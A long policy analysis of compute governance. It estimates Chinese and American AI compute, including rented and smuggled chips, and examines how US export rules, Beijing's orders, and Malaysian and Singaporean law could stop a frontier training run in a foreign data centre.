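ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s makes a good test of what "frontier-relevant" means. A B200 does about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second and an H100 about 2 × 10¹⁵, so the cluster would be worth about 82,000 H100e. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume they achieve 35% of their peak speed:

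training time = total operations ÷ (chips × peak operations per second × utilization)

= 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (36,000 × 4.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35)

= 8.8 million seconds, or about 102 days

Much training still uses 16-bit numbers, which would double the time to about 204 days. ByteDance could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 there in three to seven months, which makes the cluster relevant to frontier training by 2025 standards. A model that needed five times as many operations would take about 17 months even with 8-bit numbers, too long for a company trying to keep up with competitors.

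The same formula gives very different results for other clusters:

| Cluster | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ operations, at 8-bit speed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 B200s, the smallest cluster that ChinaTalk counts as usable for frontier work | 1,840 |
| 10,000 H100s, the low end of Barnett's range | 835 |
| 36,000 B200s, ByteDance's Aolani plan | 102 |
| 110,000 Blackwells, the first phase of Stargate UAE | 33 |

By this test, ChinaTalk's threshold of 2,000 chips is much too low, because a cluster that size would need five years. But most of the rented compute that Epoch AI tracks is at three large sites, so a higher threshold would probably not exclude much of the 1.2 million.

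### Why scattered chips do not add up

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is 660,000 H100e, which equals the arithmetic speed of eight Aolani-sized clusters. Whether the smuggled chips could train eight models that each need a cluster of that size, or even one, depends on where the chips are.

Suppose a developer divides 36,000 B200s evenly among ten sites, and the 102-day run consists of 100,000 steps, so each step takes 88 seconds. Exchanging 500 gigabytes of data after every step would take 400 seconds on a line carrying 10 gigabits per second. The chips would be idle most of the time, and the run would take about a year and a half.

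Developers can get around this by letting each site work alone between exchanges of results. If the sites exchange results only every hundred steps, waiting adds about five days to the whole run. The model usually learns somewhat less from the same amount of computation, but ten large sites could plausibly train it. A halt that only banned clusters above 10,000 chips would miss these sites.

If the same 36,000 chips were spread across 4,500 buildings, with one eight-chip server in each, working alone for a hundred steps would no longer help, because no server could hold the model while training it. At two bytes per weight, a 500-gigabyte model has 250 billion weights. Training typically takes about 16 bytes per weight, since the chips also have to store corrections and running averages. The model would therefore need about 4 terabytes of memory, and a server with eight B200s has only about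 1.5.

The developer would have to split the model itself between buildings. The chips would then have to exchange results over ordinary internet lines many times within every training step, and adding more buildings would not solve this. Chips totaling 82,000 H100e, scattered like this, could still train smaller models, but not one like Grok 4.

Inference doesn't need the corrections and averages, so the 500 gigabytes fit in a single server, which can serve customers without contacting other servers. The combined capacity of scattered chips therefore matters for a halt on operation.

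### The totals by country

The figures in the table below have different dates, and some chips could appear in two cells. For example, a cluster in Johor that Oracle operates for ByteDance is Chinese compute abroad if classified by user, but American compute abroad if classified by operator. The table classifies compute abroad by user and domestic compute by location.

"Unrecorded" chips are those the country's own government could not find from its existing records. For China, the best available proxy is the number of smuggled chips. Beijing's loan and procurement records cover some of these, so the unrecorded number is probably lower than the smuggling estimates. If the top of Epoch AI's range is right, most of the compute inside China at the end of 2025 was smuggled.

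American buyers have little reason to hide legally purchased chips, and a few large companies own much of the domestic stock. According to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026), cloud companies and others that build data centres for their own use account for 48% of live capacity in the United States.

| Country | Abroad | At home but unrecorded | At home and recorded |
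|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.0 to 1.2 million H100e in late 2026. Plausible range 600,000 to 1.8 million, with customers' identities the main unknown. | Up to 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, minus an unknown number already in Beijing's records. | 2.6 million H100e in September 2026 if officials count 16-bit operations, 1.3 million if 8-bit. May include some smuggled chips. |
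| United States | Operating: no direct count. Probably well under a soft ceiling of 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2025. Planned: 2.0 million at Stargate UAE by January 2028. | No estimate. Probably small, and mostly in clusters too small for frontier training. | About 15 million H100e at the end of 2025, if the 2025 dataset's location shares hold for all chips. Includes chips that foreign customers rent. |

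## What American law can stop in a foreign data centre

The chips that Chinese firms rent abroad are mostly American designs, and American export law still applies to them in places like Johor, Malaysia. This gives Washington considerable control over which chips a foreign data centre can buy next. It has much less control over chips that are already installed, unless an American company operates them.

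### How the law follows a chip

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make most of them. A Taiwanese firm may then build them into servers and ship those straight to Malaysia, so the chips never enter the United States. They still fall under American law because the foreign direct product rule covers foreign-made goods produced with American technology, software or factory equipment. In 2023, BIS extended the rule to controlled chips going to any company headquartered in China, wherever that company receives them, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). A chip stays under the rule when a foreign firm puts it in a foreign-made server (National Law Review, 2026).

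An export leaves the United States, a re-export goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes a chip's user or use within one foreign country. Each can need a licence. Moving the Gigabyte rack from Malaysia to Shanghai was a re-export.

In-country transfers matter most for rented compute, because a chip can count as transferred without leaving its rack. WilmerHale reports that BIS now treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer. For example, a Malaysian data centre that has been renting a large block of chips to local banks needs permission from Washington to rent them to ByteDance instead.

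A licence can also carry conditions that last after delivery. A January 2026 BIS rule on licences for certain chip exports to China required the recipient to screen its customers and keep unauthorized ones from using the chips remotely. But BIS can attach conditions only to exports that need a licence. Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand generally didn't need one until November 2026, unless the buyer was Chinese, so most of the chips now in Johor probably arrived without conditions.

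The Entity List names companies that nobody may supply with goods covered by US export law without a licence from BIS. Apex and Megaspeed have been on it since 23 November. A listed company can get around the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary, as Inspur did with Aivres. BIS (2025) extended the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, but suspended that rule in November 2025. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless the agency extended it.

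### Why renting stayed lawful

In January 2009 BIS advised companies that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it repeated the advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the customer received only the results of a calculation, not a chip, software or technology. By 2023 the same reasoning allowed a company to rent thousands of H100s that it could not legally buy.

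The 2023 rules left some doubt about whether they covered a chip in Malaysia that ByteDance uses all day. They restricted chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, which arguably includes such a chip, but BIS did not say so at the time.

In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the destination, and for the first time controlled exports of certain closed models' weights. It would have limited how much compute a country could import, regardless of who rented it.

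The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that BIS issued the same day, on chips used to train AI models, preventing diversion, and China's own advanced chips. Renting remained lawful in practice. The Diffusion Rule also remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress.

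That confusion left some companies unsure whether the 2023 restrictions still applied. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) reported that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 saying they did. The guidance covered who could receive chips, so ByteDance could not buy B200s for its own building in Johor but could go on renting them from Aolani.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, when the Federal Register published it (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026). BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS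 did not write. WilmerHale takes the announcement as a sign that the government was split.

The main new provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they are destined for a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

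TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) does the same calculation for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

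The limit, equivalent to 758 H100s, is very low. At the utilization assumed earlier for ByteDance's cluster, that many chips would need about 30 years to train a model on the scale of Grok 4. ByteDance's Aolani plan, at 36,000 B200s, has 108 times the computing power the limit allows. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import about 1,700 GPUs a year without a licence. Under the May 2025 guidance, exporters were expected to look harder at data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 8,000 H100s.

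With a limit this low, a Chinese firm would find it hard to escape by splitting its rentals. It could in theory rent 35,000 H100s by taking 700 at each of fifty unrelated data centres, but it would have to link the sites to use them for one training run. BIS counts "linked data centres" as one if they share work as a single pool, and a digital connection is enough to link them. The firm could still run a separate inference service at each site, and the owner of one site may not know that its tenant has also rented the other forty-nine.

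The rule also requires a chip seller to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them directly or indirectly. If the data centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation until the seller resolves the doubt. The Kuala Lumpur company that the engineers with the suitcases worked through would have passed a simple check of its address, but under the new standard somebody would have to find out who owned or controlled its offshore parent.

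Licences are also needed when a non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### Ninety days for existing data centres

A data centre that was already selling a "significant volume" of compute to Chinese companies has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule does not define "significant volume", though it is reasonable to assume that anything above 12 million TPP counts.

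The 90-day grace period covers only these existing services, and shipments that were already on their way get 30 days. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* incorrectly reported that the whole rule would start only after 90 days.

BIS claims that renting has been illegal all along for some of them. In the preamble to the rule, it interprets the 2023 phrase "for an entity" as covering any data centre where a Chinese company directly or indirectly bought the chips or used more than half of the compute remotely. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

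This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the advice BIS gave in 2009 and 2014. BIS had also asked Congress for authority over remote access, which suggests it thought it lacked that authority. If the interpretation stands, however, many operators in Johor have been breaking American law for years, which gives Washington leverage over them.

### Five countries, the Emirates and the exemptions

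A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. BIS reviews each application individually, considering how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with the agency. The Commerce Department can add other countries.

The rule keeps a licence requirement for the UAE, but BIS normally approves applications and exempts deals that involve only the recipients it approved in July.

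Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need the five-country licence. Their suppliers must instead send BIS a monthly report of the chips delivered, with quantities, model numbers, destinations and the parties' parent companies. Together, these reports and the licence applications should give Washington a fairly good record of lawful new deliveries to the five countries, but not of chips delivered earlier.

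The exemption for American companies does not apply to section 744.24. An American company that wants to put new chips in a Malaysian data centre and rent Alibaba computing power equal to a thousand H100s needs a licence, like any other company.

The exemption most likely to cause trouble is for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that users see. The data centre may serve a Chinese company without a licence if the chips are used only for this purpose and the supplier reports the arrangement. ByteDance probably rents much of its Johor compute for TikTok's enormous recommender system. The same cluster could be switched to training a language model, and BIS would depend on the operator to notice and report the change.

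### Stopping a job that is already running

Suppose US officials learn that ByteDance is training a dangerous model in Johor, on servers run by a non-American cloud company.

BIS can act fastest under the rule by sending an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence for specified items. BIS can write one in a day without consulting the public. Nvidia received such a letter on 26 August 2022 about sales of the A100 and H100 to China and Russia, and the licence requirement took effect immediately. The requirement stopped shipments, but the A100s already in Chinese data centres kept running.

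A letter to Nvidia about Johor would have the same weakness. A letter to the cloud company would be more direct, but its legal force is unclear. Section 744.24 covers moving chips and changing their use, not continuing a job that began months ago. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition an existing data centre would break by continuing without a licence. According to A&O Shearman, an operator that ignores the deadline faces future export restrictions.

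So the cloud company would have to choose between buying more chips and keeping its current customer. Aolani needs more Nvidia chips for its planned expansion, so it would probably lock ByteDance's account within a day or two. An operator that already has all the chips it wants and gets nearly all its income from one Chinese firm has much less reason to obey, especially if it is deep in debt.

Lenders might have more influence than the letter. Banks stopped work on Aolani's loan within days of the announcement, long before BIS had punished anyone. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns companies that finance foreign data centres to review those sites' customers now. A bank can quickly put pressure on an operator by threatening to call in a loan, but it has no access to the servers.

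Washington could also threaten to prosecute. Besides BIS's claim about 2023, it could cite an older provision, General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to use or service an item they know was exported illegally. BIS invoked it in May 2025 against China's own advanced chips. If the agency is right that a ByteDance cluster was illegal from the start, it could argue that every further hour of computing is a new violation. This is probably the closest export law comes to an order to stop, but it rests on a disputed interpretation, and the defendants would be in Malaysia or Singapore.

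The rough times below assume that officials have already identified the operator and the job.

| Instrument | Time to issue | Who has to act | Effect on a running job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a licence to an existing data centre | Weeks to months | Operator | Stops it if the operator prefers future chips to the customer |
| "Is informed" letter to a supplier | A day | Nvidia or a server maker | None |
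| "Is informed" letter to the operator | A day | Operator | Stops it if the operator complies; legal force unclear |
| Entity List | Days to weeks | All suppliers | None directly |
| Emergency order to an American cloud company | Hours | The company's engineers | Stops it |

### Orders to American cloud companies

The US government doesn't need export law to cut off a customer when Oracle runs the servers. Oracle's engineers in the United States can lock the customer out of a data centre in Southeast Asia, and American courts have jurisdiction over its executives.

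The president would probably use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency bar Americans from certain dealings with foreigners. Nobody has used it to stop a training run, and Oracle could challenge the order, but a company in that position would more likely comply the same evening and sue afterwards. It might even act without an order, as Oracle did in early November when it dropped its reported lease to Tencent after officials expressed concern.

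American ownership gives Washington the same power, but it works more slowly. The US government could press Bain Capital, for example, to have Bridge cut the power at its Johor site. But Bridge's staff would be in Malaysia, bound by Malaysian law and existing contracts, so this could take days or weeks and might fail.

The new rule may shift more compute to companies that Washington can order directly. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* expects a two-tier market in which local operators need licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. If local firms can't get chips for months, some of their customers will move to the American companies. In an emergency, this shift would help Washington more than anything in section 744.24, although that doesn't seem to be why officials wrote the exemption. The exemption may not last, because the president has since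 talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which says it is unclear what policy might follow.

When BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule, it also removed its control on exporting model weights, and so gave up one legal means of stopping an American laboratory from copying a closed model to a cluster in the Gulf. In a halt, officials would have to rely on orders to the laboratory and its cloud company.

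### Chips rented inside the United States

Section 744.24 does not cover data centres in the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them, so Chinese firms can still rent chips there. Analysts quoted by The Straits Times call this a loophole but doubt that the big American cloud companies will risk serving Chinese competitors.

The gap matters for keeping Chinese developers away from American chips, but it hardly matters for an emergency shutdown. If the US government mainly wanted the ability to stop Chinese training runs, it might even prefer that they take place in a data centre in Virginia.

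### The missing statute

BIS may lack the authority for parts of the rule. Congress gave it power over exports of goods, software and technology, and WilmerHale doubts whether that power covers services one foreign company sells to another.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this by letting BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet or through the cloud (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. A Senate version has sponsors from both parties, but the bill needs a Senate vote and the president's signature to become law (*House passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). It had neither when BIS issued its rule. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will have to be reintroduced.

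Leah Fahy of Capital Economics, a research firm, expects Congress to use the annual defence bill, due in December, to further limit China's remote access to American technology and to require chip tracking. The Democrats will control both chambers from January and, according to The Straits Times, may push for more.

In an emergency, the Act would help most with jobs that are already running. If remote use itself needed a licence, BIS wouldn't have to argue that an unchanged service was a transfer. Stopping the job would still depend on the operator obeying the order.

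### Can the agency enforce it?

The rule leaves much of the investigation to chip sellers and data centres, which have to trace owners, collect records and decide what counts as a warning sign. BIS then reviews what they send in. This makes sense for a small agency facing thousands of foreign companies, but it works less well if the seller and the data centre want the customer's business. The false records in the Supermicro case show how much a determined customer can hide even from sellers that ask questions.

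Enforcement abroad also needs help from local police and prosecutors. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in the Supermicro case. Singapore's investigators may therefore be less eager to help the next time the US makes an urgent request.

The text itself could cause delays. Analysts told The Straits Times that the government had rushed it and left drafting errors in it. A company that wants to resist an order can use an undefined term like "significant volume" to stall, at least for a few weeks, which might be long enough in an emergency.

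### Objections and replies

Cloud companies had built their compliance systems on BIS's old advice for nearly twenty years. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that existing contracts may not give operators the right to information about their customers' customers that they are expected to collect under the rule. BIS answers that restricting chip shipments to China achieves little if Chinese companies can use the same chips remotely. That is a good reason to change the policy, but it doesn't support the claim that the policy never changed.

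Singapore's government responded within hours, saying that it doesn't condone companies using their links with the country to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). It also said it was talking to American officials about the rule's scope and about "trusted access" to chips for Singaporean companies. It did not reject the rule, and seems to want easier access to chips for its own firms.

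Malaysia has more to lose. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. The case-by-case licences are the main American concession to countries like Malaysia, and should make it easier for governments that police their data centres well to get chips. Some experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* see this as an opportunity. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months.

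Alongside the offer, the rule allows for import restrictions, new licence requirements and Entity List designations when countries tolerate evasion. Threats like these may make Malaysia more willing to inspect a building when Washington asks, but they could also make an emergency request look like another move in a trade dispute.

Beijing condemned the rule and promised to take "the necessary steps" to protect its interests. Fahy thinks China might tighten its export controls on critical minerals.

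Public comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027, but companies must comply in the meantime. As of 1 December, Holland & Knight described the rule's requirements as in force and unamended. The February deadline will be the first real test of whether foreign operators stop serving paying customers because an American agency tells them to.

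## What Beijing and host governments can order

Beijing can quickly stop ByteDance's computing jobs in Johor by ordering the company to end them. Beijing, like Washington, would have to ask Malaysia to do anything about the building or its power line.

### Orders to Chinese companies

Regulators reportedly barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in its new Chinese data centres, even though it had bought more of them in 2025 than any other company in China, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*.

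Beijing reportedly gave state-funded data centres a harsher order. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that sites less than 30% finished had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to Asia Financial's *China Blocks Use of Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centres*. Regulators would decide on projects further along case by case. One private project in the northwest, which had planned to use Nvidia chips, stopped before breaking ground.

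The reported order to remove installed chips is fairly close to what a halt would require, and most Chinese data centres have had some state funding. But it was unclear whether the order covered the whole country, and the sources did not name the agency that issued it. Companies can also spend months redesigning a half-built site, whereas a halt would have to stop jobs already running the same day. The reports are decent evidence that Beijing can dictate which chips large firms use at home, but only weak evidence of how fast it can do so.

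Beijing is not publicly known to have ordered any Chinese firm to stop using chips it rents abroad. Such an order might well stay private, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. The reported bar on ByteDance, however, covered only new data centres in China, and it became public the same week the Financial Times reported that the company was training models in Southeast Asia.

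Beijing has mostly encouraged Chinese data-centre operators to expand abroad. A three-year plan from 2021 called for them to do so especially in Belt and Road countries such as Malaysia, according to Asia Financial's *China May be Hit by Malaysia's Move to Slow Data Centre Growth*. When Washington restricted remote access in November 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it economic coercion, IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown* reported. So Beijing has probably left the offshore computing jobs alone because it wants them to continue.

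### Chinese law outside China

Several Chinese laws claim some effect abroad, but none has an explicit procedure for stopping a computing job in another country.

| Law | Claim outside China | Possible use in a halt |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | Organisations and citizens must assist state intelligence work; the duty has no stated territorial limit | Learning which clusters a firm rents |
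| Export Control Law (2020) | Foreign organisations and individuals can be liable for breaking Chinese export controls | Keeping controlled technology from reaching a foreign cluster |
| Data Security Law (2021) | Liability for data processing abroad that harms China's national security or public interest | Punishing a firm that continues a forbidden run |
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Authorities can act against foreign services offered to the public in mainland China | Blocking a model's use in China, but not its training in Johor |

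The Data Security Law comes closest to covering training runs abroad, because it applies to data processing that harms China, regardless of the nationality of whoever does it. Beijing could declare that an unauthorized training run harms national security, wherever it takes place, and a subsidiary in Singapore would then be formally liable. But to collect a fine or arrest anyone, Chinese officials would need assets or people within their reach, and those mostly belong to the parent company in China.

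The intelligence law is vaguer about subsidiaries. During the dispute over Huawei's telecoms equipment, lawyers argued for years about whether the law binds a Chinese group's companies incorporated abroad. The answer may not matter much for a halt. If regulators can keep Nvidia chips out of ByteDance's buildings through guidance that no agency has issued under its own name, they can also tell the company's executives to stop a computing job in Johor without citing any law.

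### When the tenant is foreign on paper

Beijing has no authority over the Singaporean subsidiary that signs a Chinese firm's lease, but the firm can replace the subsidiary's directors and order its own engineers in China to end the training run. Singaporean law doesn't prevent a company from stopping its own run, though the company would still owe the rent.

That debt could even help Beijing, because if ByteDance stopped its jobs but kept paying, the operator would have no reason to look for another tenant and the chips could sit idle. Beijing could order ByteDance to keep paying without Malaysia's cooperation. At the price Tencent agreed for B200s in Japan, spread over five years, the 36,000 chips in ByteDance's Aolani plan would cost about $1.6 million a day.

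Beijing has less control when an independent firm runs the servers that the developer uses. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. The landlord, Malaysia's YTL Power, said reports that its sites had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers were "completely untrue". According to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026), Speedmatrix had pledged its computer equipment as collateral to Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary that financed Megaspeed. If Speedmatrix defaulted, Apex could try to seize the servers, but it would probably have to go through a Malaysian court, which would not help in an emergency.

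Ownership can also change while officials are still tracing it. MSFusion was a Megaspeed subsidiary in 2024, and by 2026 its only shareholder was a company in the Cayman Islands. To list everything Alibaba could switch off, a Chinese regulator would do better to ask Alibaba's engineers than to read company registers.

Beijing would have the most trouble halting offshore computing run by staff who are also abroad, such as ByteDance's AI teams in Singapore and the United States. Headquarters could lock those employees out of any system it administers, but a team with its own cloud accounts could keep a computing job running, and Chinese police could not go to its office to stop it.

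### Malaysia

Malaysia's current rules on AI chips govern chips leaving the country. In June 2025, after the Wall Street Journal described the engineers with the suitcases, the trade ministry said Nvidia servers were not controlled goods under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, the country's export-control law, according to Malay Mail's *Miti reviewing trade compliance* (2025). A month later, Malaysia began requiring permits to export, tranship or move American high-performance AI chips through the country.

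Malaysia's permit rule doesn't cover chips that stay in the country. The investment bank MIDF saw "zero impact" on Malaysian data centres, The Sun reported in *MITI's AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres*. The authorities can act against an exporter who ships a rack from Johor to Shanghai without a permit, but nobody needs a permit if ByteDance trains a model on a rack in Johor.

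Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, faced this gap on 12 November 2026, when reporters asked about Speedmatrix. He had no plans to investigate. If the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use", according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The next day his ministry announced that it was checking with customs whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips. Existing law let officials investigate re-exporting without a permit, which was an offence, but not computing for Alibaba.

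The disclosure law that Johari announced on 12 November would require data centres to report their locations, operators, largest customers, GPU imports and electricity use. The Digital Ministry expects to bring a bill to Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Johari has since said that data centres will have to declare only GPUs under US export controls. This suits Washington, but it would leave undeclared a cluster of Huawei chips in Johor, which could also train models during a Chinese halt.

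### Singapore

Singapore has prosecuted people over AI servers, but for allegedly lying to the sellers. Prosecutors say that between November 2023 and February 2025 three executives of the Aperia Group told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that one of its companies would be the servers' end user. Police charged the first three suspects in February 2025. They charged a fifth, Shi Bingzhe, in November 2026, along with two companies he helped run, according to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026). The lawyer for Aperia's chief executive calls the charges mistaken.

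Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that the two companies had bought 917 servers from Aperia for more than $100 million, and that Shi is due back in court in January 2027. Police have blocked the sale of a mansion worth about S$55 million, but they don't have the servers, which went to Malaysia. Singapore's home affairs minister said in March 2025 that he did not know whether the servers had gone further.

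The charges are for fraud and money laundering because Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated that position on 24 November and described talks on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). He did not say whether American officials could enter a building.

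Singapore will soon have stronger powers over the data centres themselves. Under the *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (Parliament of Singapore, 2026), which passed in October, any data centre that can supply at least 3 megawatts to its computers needs a licence, with exceptions for some government and university sites. Three megawatts can power about 2,400 H100s, so nearly any cluster close to frontier size would be in a licensed building. The regulator will be able to suspend or revoke licences, according to the *Public Consultation on Digital Infrastructure Bill* from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. The law should take effect in 2027, according to the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

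The bill also gives the minister an emergency power to direct any person or organisation to counter a serious and imminent threat to national security or public safety. Refusal can bring up to ten years in prison. But the danger must arise from a threat to the "continuous provision" of a major digital service, because the power is meant to keep data centres running. It might cover shutting down one cluster if an AI system on it were attacking the rest of the network. It is much harder to apply to a training run that disrupts no service, even if Beijing or Washington considers it dangerous. Singapore could fall back on broader security laws, and few data centres there would defy a minister for long.

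In the UAE the choice of statute would matter even less, since the national security adviser also controls G42.

### A request to Kuala Lumpur

Beijing might order a halt and suspect that one developer is still training in Johor, or Washington might want the same cluster shut down after the cloud company has ignored its letters. Either government could then ask Malaysia to cut the cluster's power that same night.

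Malaysia does not seem to have a published procedure for such a request. An embassy would normally go to the foreign ministry, which doesn't regulate data centres. Johari's trade ministry would be a better place to send it, since he has said that American officials can ask the government to confirm what is in a facility (The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026)). The trade ministry also runs a data-centre task force with the Digital Ministry, and the national investment agency, Mida, can write to every operator. None of these offices is known to have an emergency desk.

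Cutting off a data centre's electricity would be physically easy, but the legal power to do so is limited. According to a judgment in the legal database Supreme Today, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB) is the only electricity provider in Peninsular Malaysia and may disconnect a customer, after giving notice, if it finds an offence such as stealing power or interfering with a meter. In Zul Rafique's *Tenaga Nasional Bhd v Mayaria Sdn Bhd & Anor*, an appeal court held that TNB could not cut off a customer over unpaid charges when it had replaced the tampered meter months earlier. The Federal Court, the country's highest, has also heard a dispute over the scope of the power. A data centre that pays its bills and does not interfere with its meter has committed no such offence, regardless of which model it is training.

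The government could also have the king proclaim an emergency, which would let it rule by ordinance while Parliament was not sitting. It did this during the pandemic in 2021. That would be a drastic step to take over one building, and a foreign government's warning might not justify it domestically.

Malaysia is more likely to use persuasion, as it did recently. On 24 November, a day after Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related firms, the trade ministry announced that Mida would notify all data-centre operators and advise them not to host or serve the seven. The advice set no deadline and did not require operators to disconnect anything, and it is unclear whether any have since unplugged a server. But operators who want more Nvidia chips have good reason to follow it. Johari had already told them to comply with American rules or not operate in Malaysia.

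### Finding the right building

Malaysian officials would need help to find the cluster. Operators have not given Johari's ministry details about their customers in China, and most are bound by confidentiality agreements, an analyst told The Star. Lee Ting Han, who handles investment for the Johor state government, was unsure how much computing capacity firms barred by the US were leasing in the state.

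The available estimates are hard to reconcile. Industry and government sources told Mustaffa that ByteDance leases about 90% of Johor's computing capacity. Someone familiar with DayOne said TikTok accounted for less than 40% of the company's bookings and used ordinary processors rather than AI chips. The 90% figure looks far too high if it covers all data-centre capacity, since Natixis links a little over 45% of Malaysia's capacity to China.

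A government couldn't quickly work out how many chips a data center holds from its electricity use. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, but neither necessarily draws that much in use, and cooling and other equipment add an unknown amount. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* concludes that counting chips reliably would take physical audits or some way to track each processor.

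Beijing is better placed than Washington to identify which data centers a Chinese developer is using, because it can ask the developer. If the developer lies, Beijing has the same problem as Washington, which knows more about where Nvidia's chips went than about who is using them. Most of the compute that outsiders have linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, so either government could make a good first guess.

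Even if TNB cut power to the right site, it might take down American services along with the Chinese job. Four of DayOne's five largest customers are non-Asian companies, including Oracle, according to the same source. Switching off selected racks would avoid this, if the landlord knew whose they were.

### What Malaysia would lose

Malaysia could afford compensation for one cluster. ByteDance's rent on the full Aolani plan would be about $48 million a month, while Malaysia approved an average of more than $3 billion a month in data-centre and cloud investment in 2026. The landlord might also object to its electricity bill. Johari wants to charge data centres for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use, so without an exception the landlord would owe money for capacity the government had told it to stop using.

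Future investment is worth far more. These projects made up 35.2% of all investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The new American rule had not shut down any chips by 17 November, the day after its announcement, but that day shares in two Malaysian suppliers to data centres fell by nearly 20% and YTL Power's fell by almost 10%. Investors would have a much stronger reason to sell if a government cut off a paying customer's power at another country's request.

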